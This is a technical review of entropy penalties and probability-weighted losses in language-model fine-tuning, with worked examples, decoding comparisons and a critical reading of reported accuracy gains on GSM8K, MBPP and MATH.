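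So a strong penalty partly limits how much the training data changes the model's existing predictions. If accuracy goes up at $\lambda = 8$, this may be because wrong outputs have lost probability, as Dhanakshirur and colleagues intend, or because fine-tuning has changed an already capable model less. The loss has both effects, and a better score alone isn't enough to determine which one raised accuracy.

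### Losses that weight tokens by the model's own probability

Other researchers have deliberately designed losses that give more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies the cross-entropy of each demonstrated token by that token's current probability and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The factor cancels the inverse-probability reward implicit in cross-entropy, so every demonstrated token gets a reward of one.

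The factor has to apply to individual tokens. When Wu, Zhou and colleagues instead weighted each solution by the probability of its whole text, the weights were so small that the model barely changed.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place DFT in a family of losses

$$f_a(p) = \frac{1 - p^a}{a}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated token. As $a$ approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy, and $a = 1$ gives $1 - p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is $p^a(1-p)$. For cross-entropy it is largest when the token is least probable. For $a = 1$ it peaks at a probability of 0.5, and for $a = 10$ at 0.91, so the model learns most from tokens it would nearly have written itself.

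Diao and colleagues use entropy as the weight. They multiply each token's cross-entropy by the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens, divided by 3 to bring it to a scale from 0 to 1. Treating all these weights as fixed, the "Beth" example compares them with the penalty:

| Loss | Push on "Beth" (demonstrated) | Push on "Each" (model's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.90 | −0.80 |
| Entropy as a weight | +0.19 | −0.17 |
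| DFT, or $1-p$ | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Cross-entropy only where $p \ge 0.2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy with an entropy penalty, $\lambda = 8$ | −0.43 | +1.86 |

Li, He and colleagues prove the general result behind the table, that a weight that is never negative can slow or stop the learning of a demonstrated token but cannot reverse it. With only two competing tokens, DFT would eventually favor the demonstrated one, but this may take very long. Raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as many small steps as with cross-entropy, so in a short training run the effect is close to ignoring the token.

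Like the entropy penalty, DFT tends to make the model favour one token when demonstrations disagree. With a 70/30 split, its average push favours the majority token at every value of $p$, so the model moves towards certainty. The average push is zero when the split is even, so nothing corrects the model if it drifts towards one token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues observed a similar polarisation in trained models, where some tokens in the training set became more probable and others less. Connecting words and punctuation were prominent among the least probable. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. *GFT* (2026) applies the probability weight only to tokens below a confidence threshold and leaves the loss unchanged for tokens above it.

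### When it pays to trust the model

DFT produced large gains on mathematics. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6 per cent with DFT. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, but DFT lowered it to 30.1 per cent. A model that doesn't know a fact gives it a low probability, so DFT hardly teaches the model that fact.

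Li, Qiu and colleagues tested whether the strength of the model's prior knowledge explains such reversals. They measured this strength by the average probability that the model, before fine-tuning, gave to tokens in the training data, and compared cross-entropy with $1 - p$.

| Task | Average probability before training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 to 0.81 | $1-p$ better on all four models, for example 32.8 against 17.0 per cent |
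| Medical questions | 0.50 to 0.59 | Within two points on all four models |
| Reading words drawn in text characters | 0.01 to 0.07 | Cross-entropy better on all four models, at best 35.2 per cent against 0 |

They conclude that relying on the model's prior helps when pretraining has covered the task well and hurts when it has not. The $1-p$ model also did better at the larger size. After general instruction training, a judge preferred its answers in 41 per cent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters and 57.5 per cent at 14 billion.

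Noise in the demonstrations also affects how the two losses compare. On a set of science questions with clean labels, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 95.0 per cent accuracy when trained with cross-entropy and 93.4 per cent with $1-p$. When Li, Qiu and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, accuracy fell to 27.0 per cent with cross-entropy but only to 91.6 per cent with $1-p$. The model already scored 82 per cent before training, so it could already assign low probability to many of the false labels.

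Differences in how the answers were generated weaken the comparison across tasks. Li, Qiu and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers at temperature 1, which means directly from the model's probabilities, but took the most probable token in the other two tasks. A loss that concentrates probability has an advantage under random sampling even if the most probable tokens stay the same. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also sampled their mathematics answers at temperature 1. Part of the gain on mathematics may therefore come from sharper distributions and not from better reasoning. Random sampling cannot explain the failure on the drawn words, because that task used the most probable token.

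Diao and colleagues found a further exception with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already averaged 68.3 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks. When they trained it on solutions written by a much larger model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average to 69.4 per cent, but DFT lowered it to 63.5, even though the model was strong in the subject. Their own entropy weight gave 69.3 per cent and limited the loss on general benchmarks to 1.0 point, compared with 4.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. They warn that the weight also protects confident errors, and that it is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts or for any other task meant to override what the model has learned.

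That warning applies more strongly to an entropy penalty of 6 or 8, which can reverse an update, whereas their weight only shrinks it. SCALE, a method by Li, He and colleagues, first completes ordinary fine-tuning and freezes the result. It then lowers entropy by adjusting only how strongly the learned change acts on each token, with settings that can weaken, amplify or reverse that change. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SCALE averaged 37.8 per cent on mathematics, 5.0 points above DFT. This order prevents the entropy term from interfering while the model learns from the demonstrations, but the method still depends on correct answers being more probable than the alternatives by the time entropy is lowered.

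### How the penalty is computed

Dhanakshirur and colleagues mask the prompt and compute both terms of the loss only over the answer, since the model doesn't need to become certain about words that the user writes. When the model predicts each answer token, its input contains the demonstrated answer tokens so far, never tokens it generated itself.

Both terms have the same factor $1/T$, so $\lambda$ means the same thing for short and long answers. If the code averaged cross-entropy over an answer but summed the entropy, $\lambda = 1$ would act like $\lambda = 100$ on a 100-token answer, far beyond every threshold above.

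Memory is the main practical difficulty. Computing the entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, and the gradient has to pass through all of them. With Qwen2.5's 151,936 tokens in 32-bit precision, the probabilities for one position take up about 0.6 megabytes. Two answers of 1,024 tokens each take up 1.2 gigabytes, and the computation holds several arrays of that size at once.

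For their 7-billion-parameter model, Dhanakshirur and colleagues therefore process positions in chunks of 512, or about 0.3 gigabytes per array. They discard each chunk's intermediate results and recompute them to calculate the gradient, which takes one more pass through the softmax. They add up both terms over all chunks and divide once at the end. Averaging the chunks separately would distort the loss. With 600 positions, for example, each of the 88 in the second chunk would count almost six times as much as each of those in the first.

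Computing the entropy from only the most probable tokens takes less computation. Diao and colleagues found that the entropy of the top 20 tokens has a correlation of 0.999 with the full entropy, and SCALE uses the top 100. This approximation is harmless when the entropy is used as a weight. But a penalty on the entropy of the top tokens' rescaled probabilities would not act directly on the rest of the vocabulary, where the scattered junk tokens are.

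The effect of a given penalty strength $\lambda$ also depends on the optimiser. Dhanakshirur and colleagues use AdamW, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. A large $\lambda$ therefore changes the direction of the updates more than their length, and shrinks the demonstrations' share of each update. They also cap the length of the gradient at 1.0. In their runs with a Rényi order of 0.1, the gradient was 7 to 10 times that length before the cap, and they note that the cap weakened the cross-entropy part along with the penalty. The cap, rather than the order itself, may explain some of the poor results at that order.

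## From single tokens to whole answers

The theorem about support penalties uses a count of whole answers, while the training loss penalises the entropy of one token at a time. An exact formula connects the two, but it holds for text sampled from the model, whereas fine-tuning measures entropy along text from the demonstrator.

### The entropy of a whole answer

The entropy of an answer is the expected sum of the token entropies along text that the model itself writes. This is the chain rule for entropy:

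$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Suppose a model begins its solution to the cookie problem with "Each" 40 per cent of the time and "Beth" 60 per cent. After "Each" it always gives the same solution, and after "Beth" it picks one of three with equal probability. The first token has an entropy of 0.67 nats. The continuation has an entropy of zero after "Each" and $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats, after "Beth". The whole answer therefore has an entropy of 0.67 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 1.33 nats. Calculating the entropy directly from the probabilities of the four answers, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, gives the same result.

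*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the exponential of the total entropy as the effective number of answers. If the entropy is first divided by the length, the exponential is the effective number of next tokens at an average step, which the paper calls the branching factor. At 0.1 nats per token the branching factor is 1.1, but over 200 tokens the entropy adds up to 20 nats, or about $5 \times 10^8$ effective answers. These may all be correct, since 29 independent choices between two equally good wordings produce about as many.

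High entropy can also come from long reasoning. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that, among correct answers to the same problem, the longer ones have higher average token entropy than the shortest.

### What the demonstrator's text leaves out

*SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual entropy term in reinforcement learning as an average over answers sampled from the model, which follows the chain rule. Fine-tuning measures entropy only along the demonstrated answer. If the demonstration for the cookie problem begins with "Each", the measured total is 0.67 nats. That total would stay the same if 3,000 equally probable solutions began with "Beth" instead of three, although the entropy of the whole answer would rise from 1.33 to 5.48 nats.

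So the loss for this problem doesn't constrain the model once it departs from the demonstration. Problems whose demonstrations begin with "Beth" may help, because they train the same network. But if the demonstrator is always correct, the penalty never measures entropy after a mistake.

Token-level and whole-answer entropy penalties can favour different first tokens. The token-level penalty favours "Beth" because it is more probable than "Each". The whole-answer penalty would favour "Each" because the only solution that begins with it is twice as probable as any solution that begins with "Beth".

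That doesn't make whole-answer entropy the better thing to penalise. In the earlier example with 100 correct answers, a policy that put half its probability on one wrong answer had the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeded 0.43. With $5 \times 10^8$ effective correct answers, a $\lambda$ of 0.075 is enough.

Measuring entropy along the demonstration largely avoids this failure. At the token where the wrong answer departs from the demonstrated text, the bad policy gives half its probability to a wrong choice. If the good choices there had an entropy of 0.1 nats, this raises the measured entropy by 0.64 nats. After that token the measurement follows the demonstrated solution, so the low entropy of the wrong branch doesn't reduce the total. Cross-entropy also rises by 0.69 nats, so both terms of the loss are higher for the bad policy at any penalty strength. The exception, as before, is a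 position with very many good next tokens.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the probability at each position goes to tokens that the demonstrator would never write there. The chance of sampling at least one of them in a 300-token answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{300} \approx 0.26$$

If each token has a 0.01 per cent chance of being unsupported, a 300-token answer has a 3 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported token. At 1 per cent per token, the chance is 95 per cent. A good model may recover from an unsupported token and still answer correctly, but a weaker one may not. Hewitt and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts each word from the previous four and gives every word a little extra probability. Its text turned to nonsense as soon as it sampled a word outside its original support, because the resulting sequence had never occurred in training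 and the model had no useful prediction for the next word.

Neural networks drift too. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured perplexity, the exponential of average cross-entropy per token. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text. The corresponding figure for text GPT-2 had written was 61.2, so the effective number of next tokens was more than twice as high.

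They also proved that a small average error per token guarantees little about long texts. With an error of 0.01 nats per token, a length of 300 and a vocabulary of 50,000, their bound allows the entropy per token to be off by up to 27 nats. The largest possible entropy is 10.8 nats per token, so the bound places no real limit on the error in this example.

With an entropy penalty, removing stray probability lowers the training loss by more. Suppose the good tokens have an entropy of about 0.1 nats. If the stray 0.1 per cent is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, removing it lowers cross-entropy by 0.001 nats and entropy by 0.015. If it all sits on one token, entropy falls by about 0.008. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty therefore reduces the loss by 8 to 15 times as much as cross-entropy does.

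### Removing improbable tokens when sampling

The alternative remedy leaves training unchanged and excludes improbable tokens each time the model generates a token. Top-p sampling selects tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 per cent, then rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Threshold sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability, such as 0.0009.

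Hewitt and colleagues regard both as ways to undo smoothing, in which a model learns to give every token at least a little probability. Smoothing is useful when a model predicts text but harms the text it generates.

They object that top-p often deletes good tokens. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 95 per cent deletes every alternative, including "was". A fixed threshold has the opposite fault and deletes too much after a word like "The", where thousands of continuations are plausible and each is improbable. Their own method, eta sampling, uses whichever is lower, a fixed threshold or a small multiple of $e^{-H}$. (The entropy penalty also divides tokens at $e^{-H}$.)

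Deleting alternatives can help when only one answer is right. For a prompt listing countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct name, while the threshold methods also allowed other continuations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions.

Finlayson and colleagues' guarantee that a high enough threshold removes every unsupported token extends to whole answers. If the demonstrator might write each token after the previous ones, then the demonstrator might write the whole answer, and if the demonstrator is always correct, that answer is correct. In practice, though, they tried thresholds between 0.0003 and 0.002. The proof covers even the highest of these only if the model underestimates no good token by more than 0.2 per cent, which is implausible. Such low thresholds probably work because stray probability is usually scattered, as in the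 smoothing account, which the proof doesn't assume.

A threshold also can't keep a good token while rejecting a more probable bad one. After "Taylor", GPT-2 gives the fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.0022 and the surname "Hanson" 0.0017. Finlayson and colleagues developed a method that keeps "Hanson" and rejects "Sw". The largest GPT-2 computes about 50,000 logits from 1,600 numbers, so errors in different tokens' probabilities are linked. The method assumes that training has minimised cross-entropy as far as this restriction allows, and keeps a token only if every possible true distribution consistent with the model's output gives it a nonzero probability. It takes about 0.1 seconds per token, and in automatic comparisons with human text it did not consistently beat simpler methods.

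### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Larger models still need truncation. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Over the course of a passage, the models' cross-entropy on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy on their own text kept rising. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the gap shrank so slowly with model size that cutting it tenfold would take roughly $10^{10}$ times as much data. The gap shrank faster on code, with a scaling exponent of about −0.3, so the same reduction would take about 2,000 times as much data.

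They attribute the difference to rare tokens. A model may generate poor text after sampling a token it has hardly seen in training. Ordinary text has more such tokens than code, however large the training set.

Lower temperature and instruction tuning both reduced entropy in their tests, but both raised cross-entropy on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy by this measure. That is a fault in a model meant to reproduce human variety, but not necessarily in one that only has to pass a verifier.

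Cao and colleagues also prove that a model can in principle lose its excess entropy without raising its cross-entropy. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability according to the entropy of the text that would follow it. A penalty measured along demonstrations lacks this information. They call the procedure impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

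Yang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions have a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the beginning of an answer, this training can lower it from 12 to 1.2. This leaves few tokens to truncate, which explains why the choice of decoding method matters less for these models. In their tests the branching factor usually fell as an answer went on, whereas Cao and colleagues saw entropy rise. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 90 per cent, which removed the tokens that start the drift, while Cao and colleagues used no truncation.

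### Temperature

A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution without deleting anything. At temperature $\tau$, the program samples from

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/\tau}}$$

which is the same as dividing every logit by $\tau$ before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and as it approaches 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding. At 0.5 the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015.

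Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sharpening every token differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. In the example with "Each" and "Beth", squaring the token probabilities lowers the chance of starting with "Each" from 40 to 31 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of the four whole answers raises it to 57 per cent, because one answer at 0.4 outweighs three at 0.2 once they are squared. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, since token-level sharpening rescales the probabilities at every token and answer-level sharpening rescales them once over all answers.

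Greedy decoding also chooses each token without accounting for the tokens that follow. It starts with "Beth" and produces an answer with probability 0.2, although another answer has probability 0.4.

The table shows the chance of sampling a bad token at least once under each decoding method, for three kinds of misplaced probability. In the middle two columns, one good token has probability 0.999 at each of 300 positions. In the last column, there is a single position, where a wrong token has probability 0.6 and a right one has 0.4.

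| Decoding | 0.1% scattered over 1,000 tokens | 0.1% on one token | Wrong token at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 26% | 26% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.9% | 5% | 62% |
| Threshold of 0.0009 | 0 | 26% | 60% |
| Top-p at 95% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Most misplaced probability has no effect on greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. A correct token with a probability of 0.02 is still picked if every other token is less probable. When the top token is wrong, every method in the table fails at least 60 per cent of the time.

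### What a training penalty can add

If an entropy penalty only multiplied all the logits by the same factor, it would be equivalent to lowering the temperature. A user could do that with an ordinary fine-tuned model without further training, and could change the temperature for each request. Dhanakshirur and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for comparisons at a fixed sampling temperature. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because rescaling the logits doesn't change the top token.

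In their experiments, accuracy also rose under greedy decoding, though only about half as much as under sampling, so the penalty must have changed some of the top tokens. The formula for a single position doesn't explain why the new choices are better, because with two competing tokens the penalty lowers the demonstrated token's probability whenever it is below 0.5. Any improvement in the ranking must come from updates at different positions sharing the same parameters, or from the penalty helping to preserve what the model had already learned.

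The larger gain under sampling is harder to attribute to training. Dhanakshirur and colleagues turned truncation off because it would hide both the misplaced probability and the correction. That is reasonable for testing the mechanism, but they don't report how the ordinary fine-tuned model does with top-p or a lower temperature, which a developer would also want to know.

A penalty is more useful to a developer who releases a model and can't control how others sample from it. Greedy decoding returns only one answer per prompt and, as Finlayson and colleagues note, often repeats itself in open-ended writing. A user who wants several different answers has to sample, but an entropy penalty makes the samples more alike. Raising the temperature restores variety but also brings back improbable tokens.

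Another option is to sharpen whole answers at inference time, without further training. Karan and Du repeatedly pick a random position in a draft, have the model rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version based on the probabilities of the two complete answers. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on competition mathematics and beat it on a programming benchmark, while keeping more variety across samples. However, the model must generate much more text per answer, and like an entropy penalty, the method favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

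## Experiments with an entropy penalty on mathematics and code

Dhanakshirur and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with the entropy penalty on school mathematics, competition mathematics and short Python programs. The penalty raised accuracy on all three. But the models seem to have been better at these tasks before any fine-tuning, so the penalty may have helped mainly by limiting the accuracy lost to fine-tuning.

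### Models, data and training

Both models come from the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024. They are "Instruct" versions, which the developers had already trained to follow instructions and answer questions.

| | GSM8K | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | School word problems | Short Python programs | Competition problems |
| Parameters in the model | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Training problems | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
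| Test problems | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Runs per penalty strength | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Limit on answer length, in tokens | 512 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Verifier | Final number | Unit tests | Final expression, in any equivalent form |

Fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's large weight matrices and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to the frozen one. Training took about 56 updates on MBPP, compared with about 188 on the other two tasks. The runs at each penalty strength differ in the starting values of the thin matrices and in the order of the training data.

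### Accuracy with greedy decoding

The main results use greedy decoding, with one answer per problem. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for most of the penalty strengths tested.

| $\lambda$ | GSM8K | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 49.1 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 53.4 | – |
| 4 | 55.4 | – | 47.2 |
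| 6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | – |
| 8 | 58.2 | – | 46.7 |

On GSM8K, accuracy was still rising at $\lambda = 8$, the strongest penalty tested. The worst of the five runs at that strength scored 55.4 per cent and the best run of ordinary fine-tuning scored 50.8, so the gain is much larger than the differences between runs. MBPP scores peaked at $\lambda = 1$ and were back near the baseline by $\lambda = 3$. On MATH, every penalty strength beat ordinary fine-tuning, with no clear trend among them.

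The differences between runs don't reflect the uncertainty from which problems happened to be in the test set. With 200 problems, the gain of 4.4 points on MBPP is about nine programs, and the gain of 5.2 points on MATH is about ten problems. On a test of that size, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of 3.5 points. Only some of this error cancels when both losses are evaluated on the same problems.

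The peaks also slightly overstate the gains, because each is the best of several penalty strengths, compared on the same problems used for the reported score. Fixing $\lambda = 1$ in advance for all three tasks would have given gains of 3.6 points on GSM8K, 4.4 on MBPP and 3.8 on MATH. Similar gains on three different tasks are hard to attribute to chance.

No single penalty strength was best in every case. With the same model, GSM8K gained 8.4 points at $\lambda = 6$, but MBPP gained only 1.1. Dhanakshirur and colleagues leave the choice of strength as an open problem, and for now a developer would need a separate set of problems to tune it.

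### Accuracy with sampled answers

Greedy decoding doesn't measure verifier risk, so Dhanakshirur and colleagues repeated the tests with random sampling at a temperature of 0.8, drawing eight answers per problem on GSM8K and four on the others. (Strictly, this measures the risk of the slightly sharpened policy. Only a temperature of 1 gives the risk of the policy itself.)

| Task and penalty | Greedy | Sampled |
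|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, $\lambda = 0$ | 49.1 | 38.3 |
| GSM8K, $\lambda = 8$ | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| MBPP, $\lambda = 0$ | 52.7 | 42.2 |
| MBPP, $\lambda = 1$ | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| MBPP, $\lambda = 6$ | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| MATH, $\lambda = 0$ | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH, $\lambda = 8$ | 46.7 | 46.8 |

The largest gains under sampling are 19.0 points on GSM8K, 10.1 on MBPP and 9.8 on MATH, roughly twice the gains under greedy decoding. Dhanakshirur and colleagues would expect this if the penalty takes probability away from wrong outputs, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

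They also caution that sharper probabilities act like a lower temperature, which can inflate the gains measured by sampling. If the penalty only doubled every logit, sampling the new model at a temperature of 0.8 would be the same as sampling the old one at 0.4. If the old model gave one token a probability of 0.8 and two others 0.1 each, the chance of drawing either of the other two would fall from 13 to 1 per cent.

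MBPP at $\lambda = 6$ comes close to this case. Sampled accuracy is 9.3 points above the baseline, but greedy accuracy is only 1.1 points above it. The ordinary model scores 52.7 per cent with greedy decoding, slightly better than the penalised model with sampling. On GSM8K, switching the ordinary model from sampling to greedy decoding recovers 10.9 of the 19.0 points. The greedy gains of 9.0, 4.4 and 5.2 points are therefore the better estimate of what the penalty adds for a developer who can choose how to decode. Measuring what it adds under sampling would require testing each model at several temperatures and comparing the best scores.

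### Other Rényi orders

Dhanakshirur and colleagues also used GSM8K to test penalties on the Rényi entropy at five different orders. They ran each setting three times, using 200 test problems. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 47.2 per cent.

| Order $\alpha$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 3$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.0 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| 0.25 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
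| 1 (Shannon) | 55.2 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.5 |

The runs vary too much to distinguish between orders from 0.5 to 2. The lower orders fail, although the learning theorem favours them. Order 0.1 has no useful effect, and order 0.25 ruins the model at $\lambda = 8$ in all three runs.

Dhanakshirur and colleagues checked whether a low order mostly responds to the rounding errors of 150,000 negligible tokens. They measured how much of the sum $\sum_y p(y)^\alpha$ comes from tokens outside the top 100. The share was between 36 and 48 per cent at order 0.1, but at most 5 per cent at order 0.25, which failed worst. They do not explain the collapse.

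The gradient gives a partial clue about the missing gains. For an order other than 1, the penalty's push on the logit of token $k$ is

$$\frac{\lambda\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(p_k - \frac{p_k^\alpha}{\sum_j p_j^\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose the model puts probability 0.9999 on one token and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others. At $\lambda = 8$, the Shannon penalty's upward push on the top logit is only 0.011, while the push at order 0.25 is 2.0. A low-order penalty thus still pushes strongly at positions where there is little wrong output left to remove, and these updates compete with learning from the demonstrations. This could explain the weak results at low orders, but it doesn't obviously explain a fall to 18.8 per cent.

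### Training on bare answers

If the penalty works by removing wrong outputs that cross-entropy leaves in place, it should help little when each problem has only one correct output, because cross-entropy then already determines the risk. A policy that gives the correct output probability $p$ has a loss of $-\log p$ and a risk of $1-p$, so two policies with the same loss on a prompt must also have the same risk, unlike the two cookie policies.

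Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested this by removing the working from the GSM8K solutions, so the model had to reply to the cookie problem with only "6". They kept the model, the problems and the training settings the same.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy on bare answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | |
| 1 | 12.4 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 12.9 | +1.7 |
| 4 | 11.5 | +0.3 |
| 6 | 7.3 | −3.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | −5.6 |

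The gain of 1.7 points at $\lambda = 2$ isn't statistically significant after correcting for the eight strengths tested, and they don't claim it as an effect. Accuracy halved at $\lambda = 8$, the strength that helped most when the solutions included working. They take this contrast as evidence for their mechanism.

They predicted that the penalty would not improve performance, but not that it would reduce it. If the penalty has nothing to correct, it should be harmless, so something else must explain the large loss.

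Besides changing the number of correct outputs, removing the working left only a few tokens per answer for the loss to act on. It also made the model nearly always wrong on a task it had previously got right about half the time. Larger models have the same difficulty. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved about 80 per cent of GSM8K with working and 23 to 26 per cent without it.

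### The models before fine-tuning

Dhanakshirur and colleagues don't report how their models scored before fine-tuning. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the models' developers, reports 73.2 per cent on GSM8K and 63.2 per cent on MBPP for the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct model, and 75.5 per cent on MATH for the 7-billion-parameter one. All three are well above the fine-tuned models' scores, with or without a penalty.

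Scores from different laboratories are comparable only if the prompts are similar, and the developers state the number of worked examples in the prompt only for their base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026) provide a closer match for GSM8K in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*. They tested the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 test problems with greedy decoding, a 512-token limit and no worked examples, and it solved 65.2 per cent. They report 63.7 per cent after subtracting 1.5 points to allow for the effect of prompt wording. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports 68.7 per cent for the same model, also with greedy decoding.

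*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 64.6 per cent on MATH-500 for the larger model without further training. Dhanakshirur and colleagues drew their 200 test problems from the same set.

| | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.2 to 73.2 | 49.1 | 58.2 |
| MBPP | 63.2 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
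| MATH | 64.6 to 75.5 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

Prompts can make a large difference to scores. Morris and colleagues report that the untouched 7-billion-parameter model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K in one set-up and 76 per cent in another. The limit on answer length matters too, since an untouched model may write longer solutions than the demonstrations and run out of tokens on MATH. The MBPP comparison is the weakest, because Dhanakshirur and colleagues used a cleaned-up version of the problems and put one of the unit tests in the prompt.

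Even so, ordinary fine-tuning ends up 16 points below the closest match on GSM8K and 23 points below the lower of the two figures on MATH. Only an unusually bad prompt would explain gaps of that size. The penalised GSM8K model is only 7 points below the closest match, and that gap is less certain because each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

If these figures are roughly right, a developer who cared only about accuracy on these tasks would have done better to skip the fine-tuning. It's still fair to compare the two losses with each other, but the gains may come from the model changing less and so losing less accuracy. As the gradient showed, a strong penalty counteracts training on demonstrations that contradict the model's existing predictions.

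### Whether fine-tuning does this kind of damage

Other researchers have found that fine-tuning Qwen models on correct solutions can make them worse. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), Qwen2-7B's accuracy on MATH fell from 46.2 to 39.7 per cent, and the answers to about 9 per cent of the problems went from right to wrong. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes fine-tuning the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct models on Light-R1, a set of reasoning examples. Their average accuracy rose with each pass over the data but stayed below that of the original models.

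The problem also occurs in larger, newer models. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B fell from 88.7 to 78.1 per cent on MBPP after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts, another set of reasoning examples, but lost less than a point on GSM8K.

A likely reason is that these models have already had better training than the demonstrations can offer. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, their developers fine-tuned them on more than a million examples, keeping only responses that all their scoring systems rated flawless, then applied two rounds of reinforcement learning. The GSM8K demonstrations are much terser than the step-by-step solutions these models tend to write. After three passes over 1,000 demonstrations, the models may well have learned the terse style and begun to skip steps they need.

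However, when Morris and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions, its accuracy rose from 76 per cent to 83 or 84. They trained only 13 or 120 parameters, which limits how much the training could damage the model, and they picked the best of seven learning rates for each size. Dhanakshirur and colleagues used the highest of those seven rates throughout. Some of the rise may also come from learning the expected answer format, since the model reached 88.2 per cent without fine-tuning in Dhanakshirur and colleagues' set-up.

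### How well each explanation fits

The results on bare answers fit the damage explanation at least as well as the removal of wrong outputs. Here a penalty that protects the model's first choices mostly protects wrong guesses, which explains both the drop in accuracy and the lack of any gain. Accuracy began to fall between $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 6$. In the calculation with two competing tokens, the penalty can start to push a demonstrated token down at $\lambda = 3.59$, and the range of probabilities where this happens is narrow at 4 and much wider at 6. The agreement is suggestive, but a calculation for a single position can't establish what happens in a whole network.

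The results on GSM8K with working are also consistent with the view that the demonstrations weren't improving the model. About a third of the gain came between $\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda = 8$, mostly at strengths where the penalty can reverse what a demonstration teaches. If the demonstrations had been improving the model, reversing their effect should have made it worse.

On MBPP, accuracy dropped from 57.1 to 53.4 per cent between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$, although a stronger penalty should have brought it closer to the untouched model's score, which is probably above 60 per cent. Dhanakshirur and colleagues attribute the drop to over-sharpening. On MATH, accuracy levelled off at about 47 per cent, far below the untouched model's score. The penalty protects the model's first choices during training, but it evidently also produces updates of its own, which can do damage too.

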